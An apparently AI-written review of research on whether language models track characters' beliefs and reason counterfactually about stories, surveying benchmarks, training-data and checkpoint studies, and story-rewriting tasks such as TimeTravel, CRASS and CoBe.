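ExploreToM, a test from 2024, uses a computer search to find stories that models get wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on it. Training a model on stories from the same generator raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Models can evidently learn the task, though the gain could also reflect familiarity with patterns in that generator's stories.

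Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built a story generator called StorySim that gives the tester more control. The tester specifies a few key events, for example that Bob sees Alice walk into one room and she later moves to another without his knowledge. The program fills in the rest by moving characters between rooms at random. It writes the sentences from templates, so the facts are always consistent. On a five-event copy of the classic false-belief story, GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100 per cent. On new random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent and R1 scored 87 per cent. Both models therefore relied to some extent on familiarity with the famous plot.

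The researchers then used stories of 100 events and asked second-order questions, such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" To separate theory of mind from memory for a long story, they also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. This question has the same answer but does not mention beliefs. All the models did far better on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2026, beat the much older GPT-4 by only 9 percentage points on the belief question.

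Part of this gap may come from difficulty finding the relevant event rather than difficulty tracking beliefs. The plain question points the model to that event, while the question about Bob requires the model to find it among a hundred. The errors suggest that models had trouble with both tasks. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space for its reasoning before answering. When models named the wrong room, they most often chose the first place where the characters had crossed paths, as if Bob's belief could not change after that meeting. Twelve students, who answered questions about 50 stories each, averaged 96 per cent.

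### Knowing a state of mind and using it

Counterfactual judgment requires predicting what people do as well as recognising what they know. In Ben's case, one has to recognise that he did not know about the heart attack, then work out what he did because he did not know and what he would have done otherwise. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) test this connection between knowledge and action in *SimpleToM*, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after telling it that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

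For every story, the researchers also wrote down what the character would have done had she known the hidden fact, and they label this a counterfactual. "Report the mould" is the counterfactual answer for Mary, so a model answering the behaviour question must distinguish what she would have done from what she actually does. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid.

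| Model | Is she aware? (% correct) | What will she do? (% correct) | Was it reasonable? (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in each column. Claude 3 Haiku's 23.6 per cent is far below that because it usually chose what Mary would have done had she known. Larger models made the same mistake less often. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all scored above 95 per cent on awareness, but at least 30 points lower on behaviour. The exception was o1-preview, which scored 84.1 per cent on behaviour.

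Stories may encourage this error. A writer who mentions mould in the first sentence of a two-sentence story usually intends somebody to find it. A model that has learned how plots develop could expect Mary to notice the mould because the author mentioned it. If so, the model gets shoppers wrong by applying a pattern that is true of fiction. Gu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they report that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, so human readers are apparently less misled by the plot.

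Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between prediction and action, which led them to call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" in their paper *Position*. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what somebody will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. They argue that testers can safely measure prediction alone in humans, because people who can predict a partner's behaviour generally act on the prediction, but testers cannot assume this of language models.

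Their simplest demonstration is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply earns 1 point a round, while random play averages zero. The researchers measure functional theory of mind by regret, the total shortfall from the best possible play:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's score in round t and r*ₜ is the score of the best reply. Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its shortfall would have been about 0.05 points a round. Its actual shortfall was 0.97, about the same as for random play. Mixtral, the best of the language models in this comparison, had a shortfall of 0.54 points a round. A simple learning program with a table of past moves had a shortfall of 0.08.

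These models date from 2023, and the researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a model choosing a move had no particular reason to make a prediction first. Some evidence suggests that this explains part of the gap. Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but it kept choosing its own preferred outcome. Van Duijn and colleagues report that coordination improved significantly when GPT-4 was made to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. o1-preview's good result on the mouldy chips is consistent with this, since a reasoning model can work out what Mary knows before deciding what she will do. But GPT-5, also a reasoning model, still did much worse on behaviour than on awareness.

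"Broken" seems too strong if the purpose is to measure counterfactual judgment. Someone who correctly predicts how Ben would have responded to an apology has made a good counterfactual judgment, even if they then give Anna bad advice. The criticism is relevant to whether a model would also use that judgment when it acts.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tried to test both abilities at once in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two copies of the same model play a game without communicating. In one example, the first player has the role of a tailor and the second that of a surgeon. Each sees the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if both choose the same word. A choice that people can converge on without talking is a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Which word it is here depends on who knows what:

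- If each player knows the other's job, both should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, the tailor should choose "scalpel". The surgeon knows nothing about the tailor but knows that the tailor can accommodate a surgeon.
- If neither knows the other's job, both should ignore their own and choose "bicycle".

Fourteen models played 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when one player lacked information. These failures usually happened because the better-informed player didn't allow for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. In some failed games, the models tracked both players'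 knowledge correctly but still chose badly.

The right answer in the last situation is less clear-cut than the scoring implies. A clever tailor could notice that the list contains one word for tailors, one for surgeons and one for both, guess the partner's job and choose "stitches". Nobody has yet tested pairs of people on the game, so whether they would choose "bicycle" is unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have made its preferred associations easier to guess. The result for the situation with one ignorant player is more convincing, because many models ignored the prompt's exact description of who knows what.

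### Whether reasoning models cope with altered stories

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's alterations, in case the originals had entered the models' training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning on these stories. All of the models did perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, and only Grok made a mistake on a second-order one.

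On the altered stories, Claude got full marks on ten of 14 items with reasoning and four without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads the words "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would now believe the box contained shoes, although he had just filled it himself. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the necessary ability and that reasoning helps it find the right answer more reliably.

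Nearly all the models failed on two of the alterations. On the transparent container, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got none. The other alteration changed "in" to "on". Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he has no reason to search the chest. Every model got both versions of this story wrong. Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

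De Haan and colleagues think people find these changes obvious because they picture the scene, whereas a language model must work it out from the words. The models may also have responded to the familiar type of test and missed the details of the stories. Scores on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories like Maxi's, give this second explanation some support. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the following results from 2025 but draw a different conclusion from them.

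| Model | False-belief stories (% correct) | True-belief stories (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini are close to those of a model that always names the object's original place, which would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. Both models seem to answer as if the character were mistaken, even when the character has seen everything. Their false-belief scores alone, in the middle column, would suggest that they had mastered the task.

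More reasoning can also make models perform worse on these tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as the models' reasoning grew longer. They also describe Decrypto, a word-guessing game in which reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning, and all of them did worse than people. Kim and colleagues developed a method that keeps several hypotheses about a character's state of mind and reweighs them as the character acts, which is quite close to abduction. It beat o1 and R1 on several benchmarks while using shorter reasoning.

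### Results for newer models

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *CoMMET*, a benchmark that adapts a picture-book test for children. It has 591 stories told over several turns, with questions along the way about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and sarcasm. The model answers in its own words and gets credit for a story only if all its answers are correct. On the 399 stories that require no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 87 and GPT-4o scored 79. Human participants scored 76 per cent.

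The human score is easy to beat. The participants answered only a sample of the stories, and Chen and colleagues say that some overthought the questions or missed details. Even so, the score complicates the researchers' conclusion that models lack "consistent or robust" theory of mind, because the participants also lacked it by that standard. On ordinary questions about belief in short written stories, the weakness that Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 has largely disappeared. Claude Opus 4.7 got 98 per cent of the belief stories right, and all of the stories about desire or emotion.

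Models still have trouble when they must work out what a character can see. In one task, Marie asks her father for "the big cookie". The picture shows a large cookie on a high shelf, but from where he stands her father can see only a small one and a medium one, so he packs the medium one. Most models predicted that he would pack the large one. When the researchers revealed what he had packed and asked why, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the large cookie might be too big for a snack. The models failed at abduction because they supplied a plausible motive instead of inferring from the outcome what the father could see. On picture stories about intentions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for people.

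The hardest written stories combine a desire with a belief about another person's belief. In one, Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she does not hear. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop did not have the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot, because he thinks she heard him and so took her apology to mean that there were no robots. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57 per cent of such stories right from the text alone, GPT-5.4 got 48 per cent and people got 25 per cent. The models' most common error was to answer that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind, which the reader knows but Leo does not.

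## Which training produces the ability to reason about people

Newer models answer most short written questions about belief correctly, but researchers cannot tell from a score which part of training made this possible. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the text their models learn from, so researchers who study the question use open models, which anyone can download. For a few of these, the developers have also released the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

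The ability to reason about people could have come from several places. A model might rely on word statistics, for example by associating "thinks" with people being wrong. A model that relies only on these should fail a test with balanced wording. The ability might instead come from a general skill with language, which should improve with model size and the amount of training text, whatever the text is about. Or it might depend on stories in particular, because they show people acting on mistaken beliefs and then show the results. In that case, a model trained without stories should do worse on questions about people than an otherwise identical model trained on many.

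### What 41 models learned from text

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages built from 12 storylines. As in Maxi's story, a character leaves an object in one place, such as a box, and somebody else moves it to another, such as a basket, while the character either watches or is away. The last sentence stops just before the location, as in "John looks for the book in the". Every passage mentions both places twice, and the set balances which is mentioned first and which last, so a model that always picked the most recently mentioned place would score 50 per cent.

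The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer. They looked up the probability that each model gave to the two possible next words and calculated the log odds:

log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

Suppose the book started in the box, and a model gives "box" a probability of 0.4 and "basket" a probability of 0.1. The log odds of "box" over "basket" are log 4, or about 1.39, and a positive value means that "box" is more likely. A model is sensitive to John's knowledge if its log odds are reliably higher when he was away than when he watched. This measure can detect sensitivity even in a model that gets half the answers wrong. If the log odds were 1.39 when John was away and 0.69 when he watched, the model would wrongly favour "box" in the second case, but its probabilities would still have changed with what he saw.

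Fourteen of the 41 models showed sensitivity. Some of the other 27 could be slightly sensitive, because the test was strict, having been corrected for the number of models, and 12 storylines may be too few to reveal a small effect. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), reached 74.5 per cent. The 613 people who each completed one passage got 82.7 per cent right. The researchers also compared the models' size, the amount of text they were trained on and whether they had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Only size predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters.

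Trott and colleagues then tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. If people responded only to patterns that the models had also learned from text, knowing whether John had watched would not help predict their answers once a model's log odds were taken into account. For all 41 models, it did improve the prediction. The researchers conclude that people may rely on something besides the statistics of language. But the largest models in the main comparison had only about 32 billion parameters, and a better text predictor might account for more of what people do.

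Word statistics did explain one effect. When the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the", both models and people named the starting place more often than when it said that John looked for the book. The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb, because a sentence like "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" can be true even if Bo stayed at home. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would probably say "knows". A language model could easily learn from text that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. That would help it answer correctly about Maxi's chocolate, but would lead to errors when a character's belief is true.

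### How the ability develops during pretraining

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested checkpoints from OLMo 2 and an older model family, Pythia, on the same passages. The Pythia models were trained on roughly a tenth as much text and stayed at chance throughout, whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite the larger quantity of training text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. Model size and quantity of text therefore both seem necessary, though the two families were also trained on different mixtures of text.

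The researchers also tested situation modelling, which means keeping track of the facts of a scene. The models had to complete sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and "The person who moved the shovel to the van was". The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved on these before it improved on beliefs, and reached higher scores on them. This order makes sense because a reader has to know where the shovel is to work out who is wrong about it.

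Other results suggest that the model understood only parts of the scene. It could identify who had moved the object to its final place but not who had put it in its starting place, and it tended to name the mover in both cases. When asked where the mover thought the object was, it favoured the starting place, although the mover had just taken the object from there. It was more likely to make this mistake when the other character had been absent. Apparently the model detected that somebody in the story was mistaken but didn't reliably track who. In the case of the missed wedding, a model with this fault might treat Anna as the one who didn't know about her father's heart attack.

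Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models and checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same passages, after confirming that the passages were not in OLMo 2's training text. OLMo 2 passed 80 per cent on a grammar test after training on far less than 1 per cent of its text, but it needed about 12.5 per cent to get above chance on false-belief passages.

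The main finding is that scores on false-belief and true-belief passages diverged during pretraining. Small models did better on true-belief passages, where the character watched the object being moved, while larger models did better on false-belief passages, where the character was away. The scores are easier to interpret when converted into how often each model named the object's starting place, which is correct only if the character was away.

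| Parameters | "Goes to get", character away (%) | "Goes to get", character watched (%) | "Thinks", character away (%) | "Thinks", character watched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

The two largest models named the starting place much more often overall, especially after "thinks". This raised their false-belief scores and lowered their true-belief scores. But the largest model was the most sensitive to what the character had seen. With "goes to get", the difference between an absent character and a watching one grew from 2 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. With "thinks", it grew less evenly, from 4 points to 33. So scale improved the tracking of what characters know, but it also biased answers toward treating characters as mistaken.

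Kouwenhoven and colleagues give more weight to the habit. They argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well whether the character's belief is true or false. People don't quite meet that standard either, since they find the true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference is far smaller than in the models.

The habit seems to develop late. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Rivière and colleagues saw accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" drop suddenly near the end of pretraining, just as accuracy jumped on false-belief passages without the word. Both changes would be expected if the model had started to favour the starting place in every kind of passage.

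Kouwenhoven and colleagues also showed that the word "thinks" affects the answers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They measured how the network's internal activity differed between passages ending with "thinks" and the same passages with an action instead. When they added this difference to the network's activity on passages without "thinks", the model became more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. They suggest that the model learned to associate "thinks" with false beliefs because writers mostly use the verb when a character's view departs from the facts. That is plausible, but it is based on general knowledge of English, not a count of how the training text uses the verb. Fiction may well strengthen the association, because a novelist has little reason to mention that a character thinks the keys are in the drawer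 unless they are somewhere else.

### What post-training adds

An earlier study found better theory of mind in instruction-tuned models than in models fresh from pretraining, but Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it had mostly compared different model families. Size or design could have caused the difference. The checkpoint studies avoid this problem by comparing a model with its own earlier versions. In both studies, the sensitivity to belief and the bias from "thinks" were already present at the end of pretraining.

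Post-training mainly improved answers about false beliefs. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly on false-belief passages without the word "thinks", which are the hardest to answer correctly from the wording alone. The improvement came from training on examples of good replies and on pairs of better and worse replies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report similar gains for the smaller OLMo 2 models. True-belief scores mostly did not change, but the 32-billion-parameter model's scores clearly fell. Such gains and losses could cancel out, which may be why Trott and colleagues found no overall effect of instruction tuning.

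Across the 17 models, the versions trained for reasoning depended even more on whether the passage contained "thinks", and they did worse on true beliefs. Similarly, o1-preview and o3-mini scored near-perfectly on false beliefs in reworded stories but very low on true beliefs. However, reasoning models are trained to write out steps before answering, and they could not do so in the 17-model comparison because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured only the probability of the next word.

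### Shared components for belief and implied meaning

If a model had learned a separate trick for each kind of test, damaging the parts it uses for belief stories should leave its other social abilities intact. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 open models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tests at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than general language scores did. Because some models may just be better at everything, the paper also examines the internals of 20 of them.

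The researchers borrowed their method from brain imaging, which locates regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during two kinds of story. In one story given to the models, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a comparison story, a transit agency changes a departure time, leaving a printed bus timetable out of date. Both stories contain outdated information, but only the first involves a person's false belief. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit in the network just before the model had to answer, and picked the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1 per cent of the total. They set those units to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they repeated the test with an equal number of the units whose activity differed least.

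Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than switching off the comparison units did, but it did not reliably lower scores on general language tests. One would expect these results if theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning shared components.

The details make the evidence look weaker. Theory-of-mind scores fell by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than they fell when the comparison units were switched off. Much of the damage apparently came from switching off any units at all. The drop in pragmatic scores was not reliably larger than the drop on the language tests. Only about three of the researchers' eight ways of choosing the units produced the extra damage.

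In a further test, switching off units impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to things in a text, about as much as theory of mind. Together with the finding that models learn the facts of a scene before anyone's beliefs about it, this suggests that belief tracking draws on a general ability to track changing situations. A model could learn that ability from recipes and repair manuals as well as from novels. However, switching off units can only show which components a trained model uses, and those components could have developed from quite different texts.

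### Tracing answers to training documents

A more direct approach is to look for the documents behind an answer. OLMoTrace searches the training text of OLMo models for exact phrases from their replies. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the moral reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including 26,382 answers in English. More than 90 per cent of the matching documents came from a large collection of web pages, and 96.4 per cent came from pretraining rather than later stages. Only about 3.1 per cent of the answer text matched word for word. This figure was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgments, so copying more did not make the model more accurate. The researchers conclude that the model forms abstractions from varied text instead of reproducing it.

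A matching phrase is poor evidence of influence. Suppose the model's answer is that Anna should have called Ben "as soon as she could". Those words appear on many web pages about missed trains and dentists' appointments, and possibly none of them affected its judgment of what Anna owed Ben. A novel about two estranged friends could have shaped the answer without sharing any phrases with it. An answer with little overlap could also be a close paraphrase, which would be less impressive than abstraction. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not establish that a document caused a judgment.

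We also can't learn much about genre from these matches. Web pages made up most of the model's pretraining text, so most matches would probably come from them whatever the model had learned from them. The label "web pages" also covers short stories, news reports, advice columns and people's accounts of their own quarrels.

Influence functions come closer to measuring cause. They use the trained network to estimate how much an answer would have changed if training had given a particular document slightly more weight, which is a level-2 question about the training. According to *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), the usual methods assume that a few documents each act independently, but reasoning may depend on large groups of documents that work together. This would be a serious problem for stories, because probably no single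 novel teaches a model that apologies soften people. Removing one novel from the training data would then change almost nothing, even if novels as a group had a large effect.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution methods are distinctively useful for explaining why some examples were influential, since those examples are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. Nobody appears to have published an influence-function study of how models reason about people.

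### Training without books

To measure the effect of removing whole categories of text, researchers for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a large mixed collection, then trained nine more versions from scratch, each without one kind of source. They tested all ten on 27 sets of questions. The following changes are relative to the model trained on everything.

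| Source removed | Share of text removed (%) | Common-sense questions | Average of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb, a selection of web pages | 7 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 15 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19 | −5.8 | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl, a general web crawl | 27 | −8.0 | −4.8 |

Books seem valuable for their size, because removing them hurt performance more on average than removing twice as much biomedical text. The result for common sense is less striking, because leaving out biomedical papers or computer code hurt common-sense answers almost as much as leaving out books, and biomedical papers probably teach a model little about everyday life. Some of these differences may be noise, since scores on questions about books rose by 1.0 when the model was trained without books. The researchers conclude that a varied mixture matters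 more than the quality or size of its parts, which fits the general-skill explanation fairly well.

Zhao and colleagues avoided retraining from scratch by making a finished model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, forget parts of its training data. They reversed the usual training process on the chosen text to make the model worse at predicting it, and retrained the model on other text whenever its performance there began to slip. They stopped once the model predicted the chosen text no better than the original model had predicted a shuffled version of it, cut into pieces. Making the model forget books affected a wide range of abilities, including understanding text and answering questions that require knowledge of the world.

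Such a broad effect could come from the facts and long stretches of connected prose in books, rather than from anything special they teach about people. Making a model forget a text is also an imperfect substitute for never training it on that text. When Zhao and colleagues made the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, also nearly doubled on physics articles, from 5.48 to 10.64. They took this as a sign that the method works, since physics depends on mathematics, but it also shows how hard it would be to attribute a change to books alone. Even a model that had forgotten every novel would still have learned from the stories in the web's news and anecdotes.

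Later removal studies have mostly measured other abilities. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), for example, leaves out sources one at a time and reports the effects on code, mathematics and general knowledge.

### The experiment that would settle it

Hu and colleagues describe a more decisive experiment, which they credit to the psychologist Michael Frank. Researchers would train some models on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, then compare the models' theory of mind. The idea comes from studies that link children's development of theory of mind to hearing such words. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, or an equivalent one that removes narrative instead.

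To test the effect of narrative, one could train two models of the same design on the same quantity of text, one on an ordinary mixture and the other with explanations, manuals and reference works in place of fiction, biography, news and personal anecdotes. A third model would keep the stories but lose an equal amount of other text, to check whether any damage came from losing stories or just from losing variety. Each would need several training runs, because models trained in the same way can differ by chance. The tests would cover true and false beliefs, worded with and without "thinks", as well as grammar, entity tracking and counterfactual questions about invented people. If the model without stories did worse only on the questions about people, stories would have taught something that other text did not, whereas worse results on every test would mean that stories had only improved reading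 in general.

Training on a restricted genre is feasible. Some developers have trained models only on old text, and *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers, though its aim was better dialogue. Removing narrative would be harder, because people tell stories even in product reviews and questions about plumbing. Deleting every sentence with "know" or "believe" would also delete much of the talk about people, so the comparison model would have to lose equally common sentences on other subjects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues want a further version that leaves out stories in the format of the classic false-belief test, to test whether models learn from them to expect mistakes.

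Cost is probably the biggest obstacle. A small model would be cheap to train, but results from Pythia and the smallest OLMo 2 model suggest it would score at chance on false-belief tests whether or not its training text included stories. For the experiment to be informative, it would need several models with at least 7 billion parameters or so, each trained on about as much text as OLMo 2.

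## Changing one event in a short story

To judge what would have happened if Anna or Ben had acted differently, a reader has to know what they believed and also follow the change through the rest of the story. Suppose Anna missed Ben's wedding, where it rained and his speech included a sour joke about absent friends, and the two quarrelled a week later. If Anna had come, it would still have rained, because the weather didn't depend on her. But Ben wouldn't have made the joke, and they probably wouldn't have quarrelled. A rewrite of the story in which Anna comes can go wrong by keeping the joke or by changing the weather.

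### Early tests and how researchers scored them

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a standard task with TimeTravel, a collection of 29,849 rewritings of five-sentence stories. For each rewriting, one crowdworker replaced the second sentence with something contrary to it, and another changed the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. In one story Pierre, who loves Halloween, dresses as a vampire and gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the cape must be taken out of the story, but he still loves Halloween.

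Researchers usually scored a model by how many words its ending shared with a human rewriting. This rewards copying the original ending. In another of the stories, Alec buys his daughter lettered blocks, and she makes words with them. The changed sentence says he couldn't afford new blocks, and in the human rewriting he makes some instead. A model that repeated the original ending would contradict the changed sentence, yet its text would contain 22 of the 28 words in the human version.

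Qin and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 3, how well story endings respected the changed event. The endings came from human writers and 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, early OpenAI models. Human rewritings averaged 2.52. A medium-sized GPT-2 scored 2.07 after extra training on ordinary short stories, but only 1.82 after training on thousands of example rewritings. Yet the version trained on rewritings scored 77 on BLEU, a common measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 100, while human rewritings scored 65. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at 0.68 with ratings for sticking to the original plot and at −0.18 with ratings for respecting the change.

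One of its endings shows that the model had learned to reuse the original ending with a few words changed. In the original story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises, and goes on to play the best game of his life. When one sentence was changed so that Rob learns the guitar instead, the model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised to "the other person" and played "the best song of his life".

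Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, still use TimeTravel but correct the score for copying. They take the similarity M between a model's ending and the human rewriting, and subtract its similarity to the original ending:

Δ = M(output, rewriting) − M(output, original)

If M is the share of words that two endings have in common, it is about 0.8 for the original and human-rewritten endings about the blocks. Copying the original ending scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and matching the human rewriting scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But a sensible ending in entirely different words would score about zero, so the measure still depends on one person's idea of what would have happened.

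That idea is open to question, because the crowdworkers were told to keep as much of the plot as they could. A girl whose father can't afford blocks, for example, may well not get any. *Back to the Future* (2020) had people rate an ending's coherence with the changed event separately from its closeness to the original ending, and one model stayed very close to the originals but fitted the changes badly. Closeness to the original is a good sign only if most of the story didn't depend on the changed event.

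Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of comparing texts. The best-known set is CRASS, which Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published in 2022. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), it has 274 items, each with a base premise, a changed condition, one correct consequence and two wrong ones. In a question of this type, a man might walk past a puddle, and the model has to choose what would have happened if he had stepped in it. "His shoes would have got wet" is correct, but it is also what usually happens when people step in puddles, so a model that picks it by association gets the same mark as one that reasons about causes.

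Scores on CRASS also varied a lot with the form of the prompt. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) included CRASS in a test of 28 models. Adding hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, though it didn't help GPT-4. Three worked examples raised the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B by 68.7 points. The questions were the same throughout, so much of that model's original failure must have come from something other than a lack of knowledge about which consequences follow from an event.

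### Vegetarian cats

A model can also pick the right consequence because of a single word in the premise. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested this in *Counterfactual reasoning* with sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them." A second sentence said what families would feed their cats, and the researchers measured whether a model gave a higher probability to "cabbages" or "fish" there. "Cabbages" is correct, but a model could choose it just because "vegetarians" is nearby. So in another version the second sentence began with "In reality", which makes "fish" correct while leaving "vegetarians" in place.

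| Context | Correct word | GPT-2 chose "cabbages" (%) | MPNet chose "cabbages" (%) | GPT-3 chose "cabbages" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because cats are carnivores" | fish | 29.5 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| "If cats were vegetarians" | cabbages | 53.7 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, then "In reality" | fish | 51.9 | 58.1 | 28.0 |

These percentages cover more than 10,000 sentence sets that the researchers generated from templates. The third row shows that MPNet, a small model from 2020, was mostly responding to the word "vegetarians", although its results in the first two rows look competent. GPT-3 changed its answer when the text returned to reality, but it changed much less on a smaller set of hand-written sentences, from 68.8 to 56.2 per cent.

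A harder version replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that general knowledge of what cats eat couldn't help. If someone says "If the pets were vegetarians", we infer that they aren't. GPT-3 chose "fish" in 47.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 32.2 per cent when the text said that the pets were vegetarians. The grammar of "if" and "were" had some effect on its choices, but the nearby word "vegetarians" still strongly influenced them.

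### CoBe

A better test needs stories in which what usually accompanies the changed fact differs from what that fact causes, and scoring that accepts more than one good answer. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues (2026), from Bareinboim's group at Columbia University, tried to provide both in *CoBe*. They define the task by Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction, and illustrate it with the contrast between "if Oswald did not" and "if Oswald had not".

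CoBe has 2,377 scenarios averaging 38 words each. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, used language models to produce variations on it and checked the results themselves. Human activities and behaviour make up 30 per cent of the scenarios. The rest cover science and technology (18.4 per cent), the arts (16.8), engineering (12.2), economics (9.0), history and geography (6.9) and medicine (6.6).

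The researchers also sorted the scenarios by how the events cause one another. In the table below, the fork and diamond examples are invented, and the others are simplified from CoBe.

| Structure | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50.6 | A heatwave overheats a server room, which takes a website offline. |
| Collider (several causes, one effect) | 23.9 | Bad sound and uncomfortable seats spoil a show. |
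| Hybrid | 11.1 | A mixture of the other structures. |
| Fork (one cause, several effects) | 5.7 | A storm closes a school and floods a road. |
| Correlated (no causal link) | 4.8 | A driver's music goes with clear weather. |
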